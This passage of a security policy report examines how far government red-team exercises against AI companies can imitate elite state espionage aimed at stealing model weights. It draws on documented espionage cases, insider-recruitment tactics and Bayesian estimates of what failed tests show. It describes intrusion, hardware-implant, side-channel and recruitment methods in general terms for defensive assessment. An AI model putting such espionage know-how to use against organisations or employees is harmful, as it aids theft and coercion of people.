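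Researchers could also compare tests of classified military networks with tests of contractors' networks. Everyone who might find an exploit on a classified network has a security clearance, so using one there carries less risk of exposure. If agencies used secret exploits on their own classified networks but not on equally well-defended contractor networks, fear of exposure would be the likely reason. If testers got into both kinds of network with public tools, they probably didn't need secret ones.

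## Why do commercial physical tests not reproduce state close-access operations?

An AI company can hire a security firm to test whether a stranger can get into its offices, without an intelligence agency's help. *A Message of Support* (Kennedy, 2019) describes this kind of physical penetration test as an authorised attempt to find weaknesses in a building's physical security and get inside. The testers usually have a few days or weeks. They pose as staff or contractors, copy a badge or follow an employee through a door, and then leave a device or a business card to prove they were there. If somebody challenges them, they stop and show a letter of authorisation.

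Commercial physical tests are common. Coalfire, an American security firm, says it has done hundreds of them around the world. A state's close-access operation may look much the same during the few minutes someone spends at the machine, but it may have taken years to prepare, and spies sometimes alter the machine before it reaches the target.

### Two testers in an Iowa courthouse

In 2019 Iowa's court administration hired Coalfire to test the security of its buildings and computers. The contract allowed the testers to impersonate staff, invent pretexts and follow employees into restricted areas, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Iowa Prosecutors Drop Charges Against Men Hired to Test Their Security* (2020). The contract also barred them from forcing doors, interfering with alarms or entering areas that required protective equipment, limits that a foreign intelligence officer would not have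 to respect.

De Mercurio and Wynn got into all five buildings on their list, "often by trivial means" (*De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County*, 2026). They say a state trooper came across them at the Judicial Branch building, checked their authorisation and let them carry on. Associated Press (2019) reported that nobody had detected them there, so the trooper may not have told anyone.

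Early on 11 September, the men found a door unlocked at the Dallas County courthouse. They let it lock, then opened it again with a plastic cutting board. An alarm went off and they waited for the police. The deputies who came read the letter, phoned some of the officials it named and told the men they were free to go. Then the county sheriff arrived and arrested them. One of the officials had not answered the phone, and another said he did not believe the men had permission to break in.

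They spent nearly 24 hours in custody and faced felony charges that carried up to seven years in prison. Prosecutors reduced the charges to trespass and dropped them in January 2020. Six years later the county and its former sheriff agreed to pay the men $600,000, according to their lawyer (Diaz (2026), in *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard*).

The authorisation letter failed for reasons that would also matter at an AI company, though one arrest in hundreds of jobs doesn't show that such letters usually fail. The state's courts had ordered the test, but the county owned some of the property, and Coalfire had not understood the difference. Outside lawyers in Iowa also found the contract ambiguous about whether the testers could enter courthouses after hours (Associated Press). An AI company may likewise rent computers from a cloud provider in a building that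 belongs to someone else, with guards from another firm, and it can't consent to a test on behalf of all of them.

The courts had wanted to keep the test secret from the police so that the results would be valid. Coalfire's chief executive said afterwards that the firm would probably insist on warning law enforcement before testing public buildings. That would protect the testers but make the police response less realistic. Mock attacks on nuclear plants have a similar problem, because the guards know the date in advance.

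### Bugs in the embassy typewriters

On 23 July 1984, an NSA technician X-raying an electric typewriter from the US embassy in Moscow noticed an extra coil on the power switch. Further X-rays revealed circuits inside a metal bar that ran the length of the machine. *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki, 2012), a history published by the NSA, describes the search, known as Project GUNMAN. Investigators found 16 altered typewriters in the Moscow embassy and the Leningrad consulate. Each implant sensed the movement of the typewriter's parts and sent the text by radio to a nearby listening post, so the Soviets could read a document before anyone encrypted it.

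The first of these typewriters was shipped in October 1976 and the last in January 1984. Over those years Soviet engineers produced five versions of the implant. They hid its signals among those of local television stations and could switch it off remotely when American inspectors were in the area. An American technician examined typewriters at the embassy in 1978, but assumed that any alteration would be in the power system, X-rayed only that, and missed the battery-powered implants.

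American investigators thought that Soviet intelligence had most likely installed the implants while Soviet customs held the typewriters, without having to break into the embassy. NSA engineers estimated that a skilled technician could fit an implant in half an hour.

A good commercial tester can often get half an hour alone with a machine. The Soviet technician also had an implant that specialists had designed for that exact model, a customs service that delivered the typewriters to the workshop, and a listening post outside the embassy. A security firm could not assemble all that for a three-week test, or keep the test running for eight years to see whether anyone noticed.

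### A hired car in The Hague

Some state operations are less elaborate. In April 2018, four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, flew to the Netherlands on diplomatic passports. They parked a hired car beside the offices of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, according to HSToday, a homeland-security news site. The boot contained battery-powered equipment for breaking into Wi-Fi networks, with a large antenna on top (WYSU (2018)). Dutch intelligence, working with the British, caught them while the equipment was running.

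A commercial team could copy most of this. The Russians had two technical specialists and two support staff, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that a well-funded security firm could not obtain their equipment. The US Department of Justice's *US Charges Russian GRU Officers* alleges that such teams travelled to their targets when remote hacking had failed, had support from colleagues in Russia, and handed over the access they gained. A security firm can also divide the work between a travelling team and colleagues at home.

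A commercial testing firm can't protect its staff the way a state can. The Dutch escorted the four Russians out of the country within hours, while DeMercurio and Wynn went to jail even though they had permission. American prosecutors later charged the Russians, but the charges are a limited threat to an officer who stays in Russia. A state can therefore accept a risk of capture that would ruin a contractor, and can send another team to the next target.

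The Russians' cover did not hide their link to the GRU or their earlier operations. They tried to destroy their phones when caught, but investigators found that one phone was first activated near the GRU's building in Moscow (The Daily Beast's *GRU Busted Trying to Hack Chemical Weapons Agency to Hide Russian Ops*). One man had a receipt for a taxi to the airport from a street near the GRU. Dutch officials also linked the equipment to earlier operations at hotels in Switzerland and Kuala Lumpur (Infosecurity Magazine's *GRU Officers Allegedly Hacked Wi-Fi Networks Worldwide*).

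### Tampering with equipment on the way

American agencies have also compromised equipment before it reached its users. An internal NSA newsletter from 2010, which Edward Snowden leaked and the journalist Glenn Greenwald published in 2014, described how staff intercepted network devices on their way to foreign targets. They took the devices to a secret location, installed implants and sent them on. The CIA and German intelligence also secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and for decades had access to the secrets of the countries that used its machines (RAND).

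An AI data centre offers many opportunities of this kind. Harris and Harris are particularly worried about baseboard management controllers, small chips on server motherboards that monitor temperature, power and memory errors. These chips keep working when the server is switched off, and they can read the low-level software that connects the hardware to the operating system. The Taiwanese company ASPEED makes about 70% of them. Harris and Harris expect China to target ASPEED, but they report no evidence that it has altered the chips.

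Commercial testers could try a small part of this. With a supplier's agreement, they could put a harmless extra component in a server and see whether the company's inspectors found it. If the inspectors missed it, the company would know it had a problem, but finding it would not show that they could also find a state's implant. The typewriter implants looked like a solid metal bar, and technicians could see them only with X-rays.

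Harris and Harris argue that inspecting hardware on arrival is not enough against an attacker who controls much of the supply chain. A former intelligence official told them that the only guaranteed defence was to control every component from the mine to final assembly. That is probably true, but GUNMAN shows that a careful buyer can protect equipment well without such control. Before sending about ten tons of replacement equipment to Moscow, the NSA X-rayed each item, recorded what it should look like inside, and sealed it in bags that the Soviets could not copy. As far as the agency knows, nobody tampered with any of it. However, an AI data centre receives far more equipment than an embassy, and some of it comes from factories in China, where someone could tamper with it before the buyer first X-rays it.

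### Listening to stray signals

Electronic equipment gives off radio waves, heat and sound, and its power use varies as it works. An eavesdropper can sometimes work out from these signals what the equipment is doing. Security specialists call such leaks compromising emanations, and exploiting them is a kind of side-channel attack. In one of RAND's examples, the CIA studied the emissions of an Egyptian cipher machine and then picked them up with microphones in an office below the Egyptian embassy.

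The size of a model's weights helps protect them here too. Suppose a spy could collect 1,000 bits of useful information a second. At that rate, one terabyte (eight trillion bits) would take about 250 years to collect, but a 256-bit encryption key would take a quarter of a second. Many experts therefore think the greater danger is that a spy could collect a key and use it to decrypt weights obtained another way.

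Harris and Harris go further and think it plausible that some states could collect weights directly "under certain conditions", but the evidence for this is redacted. In the one demonstration they describe, an attacker used the hardware's power use to work out only the architecture of a small AI model. Side-channel attacks were also one of the two vectors on which RAND's experts disagreed most, so a company has little firm basis for deciding how much to spend on them.

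Some of the testing is affordable. RAND cites researchers who extracted decryption keys from outside a room with $3,000 worth of equipment. A commercial team with the right specialists could repeat published attacks on a company's own machines, and with a bigger budget it could rent a nearby building and listen for months. But the team could not tell the company what an intelligence agency's secret receivers would pick up. Passing the test would give the company good evidence that it can resist the published attacks, but very little evidence that it can resist secret ones.

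### What a commercial team could add

RAND lists seven ways of gaining physical access to a system. The table shows how much of each a commercial team could imitate, and adds emissions and equipment tampering. The division between companies and states is this report's judgement, not RAND's, and is based on RAND's descriptions and the cases above.

| Route | What a commercial team could do with more money and time | What a state could add |
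|---|---|---|
| Reaching a machine directly | Spend months posing as cleaners or maintenance staff | Cover identities and companies built up over years |
| Leaving a device for staff to plug in | Build its own devices | Devices that routine inspections miss |
| Reaching staff devices elsewhere | Try hotels and homes, if everyone affected consents | Border searches and existing access to hotels |
| Defeating electronic locks and cameras | Buy the same models and look for flaws | Secret flaws it already holds |
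| Opening protected hardware | Hire a laboratory to try known methods | Specialists who do it at scale |
| Armed break-in | Stage one with simulated weapons | Real violence |
| Military takeover | Run a tabletop exercise | Soldiers |
| Collecting emissions | Repeat published attacks over months | Secret receivers and analysis |
| Tampering with equipment | Alter a server with the supplier's agreement | Interception in transit, or ownership of the supplier |

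Extra money would help most with the first four rows. A tester with six months can learn the guards' routines, find out which contractor services the cooling system, and arrive in the right uniform on the right day. Real thieves also use these methods. Attackers posing as overnight janitors installed keystroke recorders at a London office of the Japanese bank Sumitomo Mitsui in an attempt to steal hundreds of millions of pounds.

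A state may prefer simple break-in methods. RAND points out that if a building is easy to enter, a capable adversary can anonymously hire local criminals to break in, with almost no risk to its own people. A commercial test could imitate that sort of break-in very well. The test becomes a weaker guide once the company has closed the easy routes and an attacker has to rely on altered equipment or secret ways of opening equipment.

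Testers would also need government help for some of the remaining methods, however much the company paid. They can't search an engineer's laptop at an airport or intercept a server in the post without the owner's consent. Approaching employees with bribes or threats raises separate problems.

### A data-centre visit with former special forces

Harris and Harris tried something between a commercial test and a state operation. In November 2024, they and several former special forces operators and intelligence professionals visited a data centre that housed AI computers for a large cloud company. They asked who had made the fire alarms, which firm had constructed the building and where the minerals in the chips had been processed.

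They found the security uneven. Staff made it hard to photograph the computer halls but had overlooked a weakness that the published report redacts. The data centre had cost about $2 billion, and one former operator estimated that an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component. Asked how long repairs would take, the site's head of security answered, "A year? Six months at least." One operator said cheap additions to the building could block the simplest versions of the attack.

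Nobody attacked the data centre, so the cost and the chance of success are experts' estimates. The attack would also have disabled the building without stealing anything, and good protection against sabotage does not necessarily protect the weights. But the head of security's answer supports the claim about the damage, and the visit shows how much people with state experience can notice without secret equipment. They asked Harris and Harris to withhold the details because the weaknesses were so serious and cheap to exploit.

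Harris and Harris also told *Time* that they had learned of a theft of intellectual property from a large American technology company's AI data centre, and of an attempt to disable another by attacking a single component (Perrigo, in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*). They named neither company. OpenAI replied that the claims about its security appeared to be outdated. Greg Allen, an outside expert, agreed that Chinese intelligence had an advantage over the companies' defenders, but he cited criminals who had hacked Nvidia, which is better evidence about network security than about physical security.

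Harris and Harris recommend bringing in people with this kind of experience while a data centre is still being designed. This matters a great deal for emissions, because builders have to plan the shielding and the distance between air ducts and sensitive equipment in advance. An agency that used a secret receiver to show that a finished building leaked might expose the receiver and leave the company with a problem it could not fix.

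### Why an agency would hold back its devices

The NSA's study of the typewriters the Soviets had bugged is a good guide to what an American agency would fear. Its engineers took altered and unaltered machines apart side by side, filmed each part and worked out how the implant turned keystrokes into radio signals. They could also tell that the Soviets knew how American inspectors worked, because the implant filtered out the signals that one type of American bug detector was designed to pick up.

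The discovery also exposed the implants in other buildings. The first shipment back from Moscow contained six altered typewriters. NSA staff then taught people from other agencies what to look for, and they found seven more in the Moscow embassy and three in Leningrad. The agency later briefed American allies. If a description of an American implant found in a California data centre got out, it could lead to a similar search in foreign ministries.

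Finding one implant might even lead to the discovery of a different kind. GUNMAN began because an ally found a Soviet bug in its own embassy in 1983. That bug was in a different kind of equipment and worked very differently from the ones in the typewriters. But NSA analysts reasoned that nobody would spend so much developing a device and make only one, and that the Soviets would surely have targeted the United States as well.

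The US government did not keep the discovery secret for long either. President Reagan authorised the project personally, and at first the White House let the NSA tell only a handful of senior officials. CBS News reported the discovery eight months after it happened. The director of the CIA demanded a list of everyone the NSA had briefed, but dropped the search for the leaker because too many people knew. An AI company would struggle to keep such a secret longer, because most of its staff lack clearances.

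Physical devices are in one way safer to test than software, because they can't be copied into a backup or uploaded to an antivirus company, and the agency can retrieve them afterwards. If the testers stayed close by and removed a device after an hour, the risk might be small. But they would learn only that they could install it, which they probably knew already. To find out whether the company would notice it, they would have to leave it in place for months, where any technician who opened the machine could find it.

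## Would testers try to recruit or pressure the company's employees?

A spy can try to persuade a company's employees to hand over its secrets. Participants in RAND's workshop on algorithmic insights put this threat first, so a team imitating an elite state would have good reason to try it. But testers would probably stop well short of a real recruitment, because it would require deceiving or frightening people who had not agreed to take part. No public account describes an agency trying a mock recruitment at an AI company, so this is an inference from how such operations work.

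### Five ways to use people

RAND lists five human-intelligence vectors and gives examples of each.

| Vector | What the attacker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bribes and cooperation | Pays or persuades an employee, or finds one with a grievance | Ana Montes, who opposed US policy in Central America and spied for Cuba inside American intelligence for over a decade |
| Extortion | Threatens employees or their families | Russia's alleged threats to kill the families of Ukrainian intelligence officers |
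| Candidate placement | Trains someone to win a job at the target | Marcus Klingberg, deputy head of an Israeli research institute, who passed weapons research to the Soviet Union |
| Organisational leverage | Uses an investment, grant or contract to gain access | Huawei, which US prosecutors accused of using its business with American companies to steal trade secrets |
| Organisationally approved access | Gets the agreement of some or all of the leadership, often secretly | Carnivore, an FBI tool for monitoring internet traffic with a court's permission |

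Recruiters don't have to say whom they work for. A Chinese officer can pose as an investor or a campaigner. If an employee thinks AI is advancing too fast, the officer can propose a scheme that seems likely to slow it down. The employee may never know that a state is involved, so loyalty to the United States offers limited protection. Recruiters can also create leverage by asking for a file that seems harmless, then threatening to expose the employee for copying it.

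### Xu Yanjun and GE Aviation

The Sixth Circuit, a U.S. appeals court, described one Chinese recruitment in detail in *United States v. Xu* (2024). According to the ruling, Xu Yanjun of China's Ministry of State Security and his colleagues spent years inviting foreign aviation experts to give paid talks in China. In March 2017, David Zheng, who worked on composite fan blades at GE Aviation, received a LinkedIn message from a man who said he ran a Nanjing university's international exchange office.

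Zheng accepted the invitation without telling GE. He warned his hosts that he could not share the company's proprietary information, but before the trip he downloaded five restricted training files to his own computer. In China he met Xu, who used a false name, and received $3,500 for his expenses and the talk.

The FBI interviewed Zheng that November, and he agreed to cooperate. At the bureau's direction, he offered to take part in another exchange, and Xu asked him to bring his work laptop to Europe. Belgian police arrested Xu in April 2018. He was carrying blank memory cards and $7,000 in envelopes, and investigators recovered photographs of Zheng's family. Xu received a 20-year sentence, which the appeals court upheld in July 2024. President Biden granted him clemency that November in a prisoner swap, as Rumpf-Whitten and Heinrich reported in *US swaps prisoners with China, releasing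 3 convicted spies* (2024).

Xu's approach required no secret technology, but it took time. Thirteen months passed between the LinkedIn message and the arrest, and the request for the laptop came only after Zheng had accepted a trip and a payment. Testers who sent a similar message could find out within days whether an engineer reported it, but would need much longer to find out whether the engineer would hand over a laptop.

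### Linwei Ding and Google

Linwei Ding, also known as Leon, is the Google engineer whose January 2026 conviction Feith cited to Congress. Prosecutors said he began taking files on Google's AI infrastructure about three years after he joined, while a young Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him. He later founded a company in China and applied to a Chinese government talent programme, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026).

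The jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit China's government (Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026)). The theft convictions stand. The Justice Department had called the case "a calculated breach of trust" in *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, but according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, the evidence at trial showed an "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" theft.

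Ding was sentenced on 1 September to one day short of a year in prison and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). He is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026).

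The case therefore does little to show that Chinese intelligence recruits AI engineers, but it is good evidence that an insider can take thousands of pages without much skill. A company doesn't need anyone to act as a spy to check whether it would catch someone like Ding.

### The engineer who helped deliver Stuxnet

Journalists have reported that Dutch intelligence recruited an engineer to help get Stuxnet into Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, but their accounts conflict. *Revealed* (Zetter and Modderkolk, 2019) described an Iranian who posed as a mechanic from a front company. An earlier front company had made the Iranians suspicious, according to NL Times' *Netherlands played crucial role in sabotaging Iran's nuclear program* (2019). The second company got the engineer into the plant several times. He collected details that the Americans and Israelis used to adapt the worm, then brought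 the worm in on a USB stick in about September 2007.

In 2024 the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant named a different man, Erik van Sabben, a Dutch engineer who worked in Dubai, did business in Iran and had an Iranian wife. The newspaper had interviewed dozens of people, 19 of them from the Dutch services (DutchNews.nl's *Dutch engineer carried out Iranian nuclear sabotage*, 2024). One source said the worm was in a water pump that Van Sabben installed. Ralph Langner, who had analysed Stuxnet in depth, replied that "a water pump cannot carry a copy of Stuxnet" (SecurityWeek's *Dutch Engineer Used Water Pump to Get Billion-Dollar Stuxnet Malware Into Iranian...*). According to Erasmus School of Law's *The Stuxnet Operation*, the recruit may not have known what he was carrying, and it is not certain that the Dutch service played an active part.

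In both versions the recruit was an outsider with a believable reason to visit the plant, and the preparations took about two years or more. An AI company also lets in outsiders, such as maintenance technicians, but it can't consent to a test on their behalf.

### Why the company's consent is not enough

A company owns its files and can let testers read them, but it has much less right to let testers deceive its staff, and none to let them approach an employee's husband or parents. It can warn employees that mock approaches may happen, as many companies do with fake phishing emails. RAND favours mock attacks that check whether staff report them. A warning might reasonably cover a suspicious job offer, but hardly months of false friendship. It could not justify a convincing threat to an employee's family, because the employee's fear would be real.

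Choosing whom to approach would also be difficult. Xu generally targeted people with connections to China. Testers who copied him would single out Chinese-born engineers and those with relatives in China, and the company would be helping them do it. Choosing staff at random would be fairer but less realistic.

The testers and the company would also have to decide in advance what happens to an employee who accepts a recruitment offer. That person may have committed a crime, but perhaps only because the testers made the offer. Employees have less reason to refuse if the company promises that nobody will be punished, but without that promise they may see the exercise as a trap. The CIA has the most experience of recruiting spies, but American law gives it no internal security role, so the FBI might have to run any such test.

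A failed approach could also damage the company's security. RAND cites a Defense Department finding that in almost 40% of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. Companies therefore depend on staff to report such behaviour, and staff may be less willing to do so if they learn that their employer helped an agency deceive them. But people who expect tests may also report more odd offers. The outcome would depend a lot on how the company treated employees who failed the test.

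### What an approach gives away

Secrecy matters less in recruiting employees than it does for a zero-day. James Olson, a former CIA counterintelligence chief, testified at Xu's trial that the step-by-step process for recruiting spies is "universal" among intelligence services. An agency would still want to hide its officers, their cover identities, how it chose a particular engineer, and what it knew about the engineer's debts or politics.

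An employee who did the right thing and gave the whole correspondence to the company's security team would expose much of this. Zheng's cooperation led the FBI to Xu himself, and the seized phones contained documents and messages about Xu's intelligence work. Somebody wiped one phone remotely after the arrest, but investigators still got information from others.

Testers could avoid most of the risk by copying Xu's first steps, as described in the court record. A LinkedIn message and an invitation to give a paid talk would reveal nothing about American methods, and a private firm could send them. The employees' rights are a stronger objection to such a mild approach than the need to protect the agency's secrets. Secrecy becomes a serious obstacle if the agency uses its own officers, cover identities or intelligence about the target.

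### Giving testers an employee's account

The simplest substitute for recruiting an employee is to give the testers an employee's credentials. RAND includes this in its standard for SL3. The testers can then find out which files the account opens, whether it lets them reach the weights, and how long the security team takes to notice.

Giving testers an employee's account measures the damage an insider could do, but not how easily a spy could recruit one. It may understate the damage, because an outsider with a borrowed account doesn't know which alarms everybody ignores and can't ask a friend at work to approve a change. The result also depends on whose account the testers get, so they should try several, including those of an ordinary engineer and a system administrator.

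### Role-players

A consenting employee can supply that missing knowledge. The company asks a volunteer to steal a dummy file by any non-violent means, and tells almost nobody else. This tests the monitoring software and the volunteer's colleagues together. Zheng did something similar for the FBI when he pretended to be willing to help Xu again. But a volunteer knows nobody will go to prison, and may act more calmly than a frightened or guilty employee would.

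Role-players can also test candidate placement, since the company can reasonably consent to a test of its own hiring. A tester applies for a job with an invented career and sees whether the background check catches it. A state's candidate would be harder to catch, because a state can use an agent it trained long before choosing the target, and that agent may have real degrees and references. To test organisational leverage, a role-player could pose as an investor who wants staff to adopt particular software, but a review of the company's actual investors and contracts would probably find more.

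### Testing employees' integrity

RAND's standard for SL4 includes "occasional employee integrity testing". The term covers both questionnaires that try to predict dishonesty and staged temptations, and RAND does not specify which it means. RAND says that it is unclear how well the approaches predict behaviour, but that at least some have been shown to deter misconduct. It cites no study for the deterrence claim, so the claim is weak support for testing AI engineers.

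Police forces have tested officers with staged temptations, such as having someone hand an officer a wallet full of cash. Even if these tests deter theft, similar tests may not deter espionage. An officer decides what to do with the wallet in minutes and knows that keeping it is wrong, while a recruiter like Xu spends months making each request seem normal.

Staged offers are also a poor way to estimate how many employees a spy could recruit. Suppose testers make a realistic offer to 50 randomly chosen employees and all of them refuse. At the usual 95% confidence level, up to about 6% of the staff might still accept. That would be about 60 people at a company of 1,000, and a spy may need only one. The tests are more useful for measuring how many people report an offer and how quickly the security team responds.

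### Counting who could act alone

A company can also count how many people could do serious harm alone, without deceiving anyone. Under RAND's SL3 standard, up to 20 people may copy the weights, 50 may work with them directly on an isolated network, and 100 may use a more restricted connection. Suppose, for illustration, that each employee independently has a one in a hundred chance of accepting the right offer.

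| People with access | Chance that at least one would accept | Chance that at least two would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 2% |
| 50 | 39% | 9% |
| 100 | 63% | 26% |

With these numbers, cutting access from 100 people to 20 helps a great deal, as does requiring two people for every sensitive action. RAND's standards include both measures. At SL3, several people must approve each full copy of the weights, and at SL5 nobody may work with the system alone.

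The second column assumes that a spy would have to recruit both people. But a recruited employee might steal a colleague's password or get a busy colleague to approve a request without reading it. A role-player can test this by submitting a harmless but plainly improper request and seeing who approves it.

RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the model weights. Some said the weights could not be secure unless that number fell to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. Tighter limits can slow daily research even if no spy ever approaches an employee.

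## What does a failed attack show when the strongest methods were left out?

Suppose a government team attacks an AI company without using secret exploits, altered hardware or approaches to staff. If the team copies the model weights, an elite state could almost certainly do so too, since it has all the team's tools and many more. (RAND defined its attacker categories so that each includes everything the weaker ones can do.) If the team fails, the company learns only that one group with limited tools did not get in, and an attacker with better tools might still get in easily.

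*Penetration Testing* (2009), an overview of the field, states that a test can find vulnerabilities but "cannot prove the absence of vulnerabilities". That is true even of a test with no restrictions. A failed attack shows less when the test is restricted, because the team cannot find a weakness that only a forbidden method would reach.

Testers also have to prove that a successful attack reached its target. *GreyZone* (2026), which deals with attacks on AI agents, points out that an agent saying it has disclosed private information does not establish a leak. Someone has to show that the information reached an unauthorised recipient. At an AI company, the testers could prove their access by bringing back a dummy file that the company had stored beside the weights.

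### A worked example

Under Bayes' rule, a failed attack is evidence that a company is secure only to the extent that secure companies are more likely than vulnerable ones to repel it. A secure company will usually repel the testers, but if the testers' tools are weak, many vulnerable companies will too, so a failed attack does little to show whether the company is secure.

In an example with invented figures, an elite state could break into 800 of 1,000 companies, so the starting probability that any one company is vulnerable is 80%. The other 200 are secure and repel the testers 95% of the time. The remaining 5% allows for false alarms, such as testers copying a decoy and mistaking it for the real weights. The restricted team misses 60% of the vulnerable companies.

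The team will then fail at 480 vulnerable companies and 190 secure ones. About 72% of the companies that repelled it are vulnerable:

(0.8 × 0.6) / (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.95) ≈ 72%

The restricted team's failed attack lowers the belief that the company is vulnerable only from 80% to about 72%. A full-strength team that misses 20% of vulnerable companies would fail at 160 of them and at the same 190 secure ones, so its failure would lower the belief to about 46%. But if the restricted team gets in, the belief rises to about 97%, almost as high as after a successful attack by the full-strength team.

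The 60% could arise if half of the vulnerable companies have a weakness the restricted team can use, and the team finds it 80% of the time. The team then gets into 40% of the vulnerable companies. The full-strength team is equally skilled but can use every kind of weakness, so it gets into 80%.

Nobody has published a real miss rate for attacks on AI companies, so any estimate rests on assumptions. The table shows how much those assumptions change the probability, given one failed attack, that an elite state could get in.

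| Starting belief | Testers miss 20% | Testers miss 40% | Testers miss 60% | Testers miss 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17% | 30% | 39% | 49% |
| 80% | 46% | 63% | 72% | 79% |
| 95% | 80% | 89% | 92% | 95% |

The miss rate probably rises as a company improves its defences, because the ordinary routes close first. If only one in ten vulnerable companies still had a weakness open to the team's methods, the team would miss 92% of vulnerable companies, and a failed attack would lower the estimated chance that a company is vulnerable from 80% to about 79%. A well-defended company may well deserve a starting estimate below 80%, but someone would have to examine its defences separately to justify that.

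The same failed attack can be good evidence about weaker attackers. Suppose the company thought there was a 50% chance that a crime syndicate could get in. Suppose also that the restricted team had roughly a syndicate's tools and would fail to get into 20% of the companies that a syndicate could enter. The team's failure would then lower the company's estimate to 17%. If a test report doesn't name the attacker, readers have to guess which of these conclusions applies.

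### Why a strong defence on one route doesn't offset a gap on another

An attacker needs only one route, and will choose the one that works. Suppose testers try 30 of RAND's 38 attack vectors and fail with all of them. This doesn't show that the company is at least 79% secure, because any of the eight they left out might succeed. RAND warns that extra investment against unauthorised code "does not compensate for gaps" in defences against physical access or human intelligence. A company might protect its main copy of the weights well and still lose them through a less secure second copy.

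If each of the eight untested vectors independently had a 10% chance of leading to the weights, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%. This is probably too pessimistic for a well-designed company. RAND's experts counted a vector as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if the attacker still had to combine it with others. RAND also recommends independent layers of security (two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5), so that an attacker who gets through one still faces the rest.

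Layers make a failed attack harder to interpret, though. A team that can't use a zero-day may never get beyond the first layer. The company then has good evidence about that layer and none about the other seven, which could be badly configured or could all depend on the same administrator's password. (Testers can partly repair this by starting the attack from further inside.)

### Short tests and few attempts

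RAND's feasibility scores describe a single operation, and RAND notes that many attempts raise the chance that one succeeds. Suppose a state has a 5% chance of stealing the weights each time it tries. A test that copied one of its operations perfectly would fail 95% of the time, but if the state ran twenty independent operations, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 64%.

Time is another limit. European Union rules require some large financial firms to undergo realistic attacks, and the active part must last at least 12 weeks (84 days), according to *DORA Article 26. Threat-Led Penetration Testing, in full*, an unofficial guide. That is much longer than the 41 hours one American weapons-testing team had. But in the cases that the security firm Mandiant investigated in 2025, spies went undetected in a network for a median of 122 days (*M-Trends 2026*, 2026). Comparing the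 two figures understates the difference, because Mandiant counts from when the attacker is already inside, whereas testers may spend most of their 12 weeks getting in.

Researchers have occasionally tried to measure how long a break-in takes. *Conference Report* describes an experiment, presented in 1996 by two researchers from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, in which students attacked a computer system. The times between breaches seemed to follow an exponential distribution with an average of four hours. In such a distribution, the chance of a breach in the next hour stays the same however long the attackers have already tried.

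An AI company should be much harder to break into than the students' system, but the same curve gives a rough idea of what a short test can miss. If a full-strength team needed a year on average to break into a vulnerable company, it would still fail in a 12-week test about 79% of the time. That failure would lower an 80% belief that the company is vulnerable only to about 77%. With these figures, a short test using every secret tool would be weaker evidence of security than the restricted test in the earlier example. An agency that risks a rare exploit in a test should give the team enough time to benefit from it.

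Repeated failures by a restricted team are weaker evidence than the same number of independent failures, because the team leaves out the same methods every time. Half of the vulnerable companies in the example have no weakness the team can use, so the team would miss them however often it returned. One failure lowers the belief that the company is vulnerable from 80% to about 71%, four lower it to about 67%, and further failures would hardly lower it. If each attack instead had an independent 60% chance of missing a vulnerable company, four failures would lower the belief to about 34%. (These figures leave out false alarms to keep the arithmetic simple.)

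Software engineers face a similar problem when a program passes thousands of tests. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) lists some discouraging explanations for such a record: the inputs may have been easy, or the procedure that generates them may systematically leave out the ones that cause failures. An assessor needs other evidence to rule these out, because more tests of the same kind can't. A ban on certain attack vectors deliberately creates this sort of gap in the testing.

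Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues showed in *Too good to be true* (2016) that unanimous results can reduce confidence when a systemic failure is possible. If a government team attacked every leading AI company for two years and never broke into any of them, officials should question the team and its rules before crediting the companies' security.

### Do states need their best methods?

A restricted test is arguably more useful than these examples suggest. Most state intrusions on record used ordinary methods, so a company that can resist them can resist most of what states actually do.

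Rob Joyce made this argument in a public talk, *Disrupting Nation State Hackers* (2016), while running the NSA's hacking unit. He said that state reliance on zero-days was "not that common", and that persistence and focus would get an attacker into a big corporate network without one (The Register, 2016). He said attackers succeed by knowing the network better than the people who set it up, and by waiting for someone to leave a known flaw unfixed (Fortune, 2016). An intelligence official has little reason to advertise secret exploits in public, but studies of published attack reports broadly agree with Joyce.

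*Software Updates Strategies* (Di Tizio, Armellini and Massacci, 2022) draws on reports of 352 campaigns by 86 skilled hacking groups, not all of them working for states, between 2008 and January 2020. The attackers exploited software flaws in 162 campaigns. In 119 of those, they used only flaws already listed in the main public database. The other 43, about 12% of all campaigns, involved at least one unpublished flaw. Deceptive emails were by far the most common way in.

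Some of the campaigns may be misclassified, because for 38 of those with no reported software flaw, the public accounts did not establish how the attackers got in. Even if all 38 had used unpublished flaws, the share using them would rise only to about 23%.

A larger study, *A Decade-long Landscape of Advanced Persistent Threats* (Yuldoshkhujaev, Jeon and colleagues, 2025), produced a similar range. It used a language model to search 1,509 reports from 2014 to 2023 and found zero-days in 204, or 13.5%. However, it could extract information about zero-days from only 839 of the reports, and among those the share is about 24%. The share also varies widely between groups. APT28, a Russian group, used zero-days in 22 of its 64 campaigns, or 34%.

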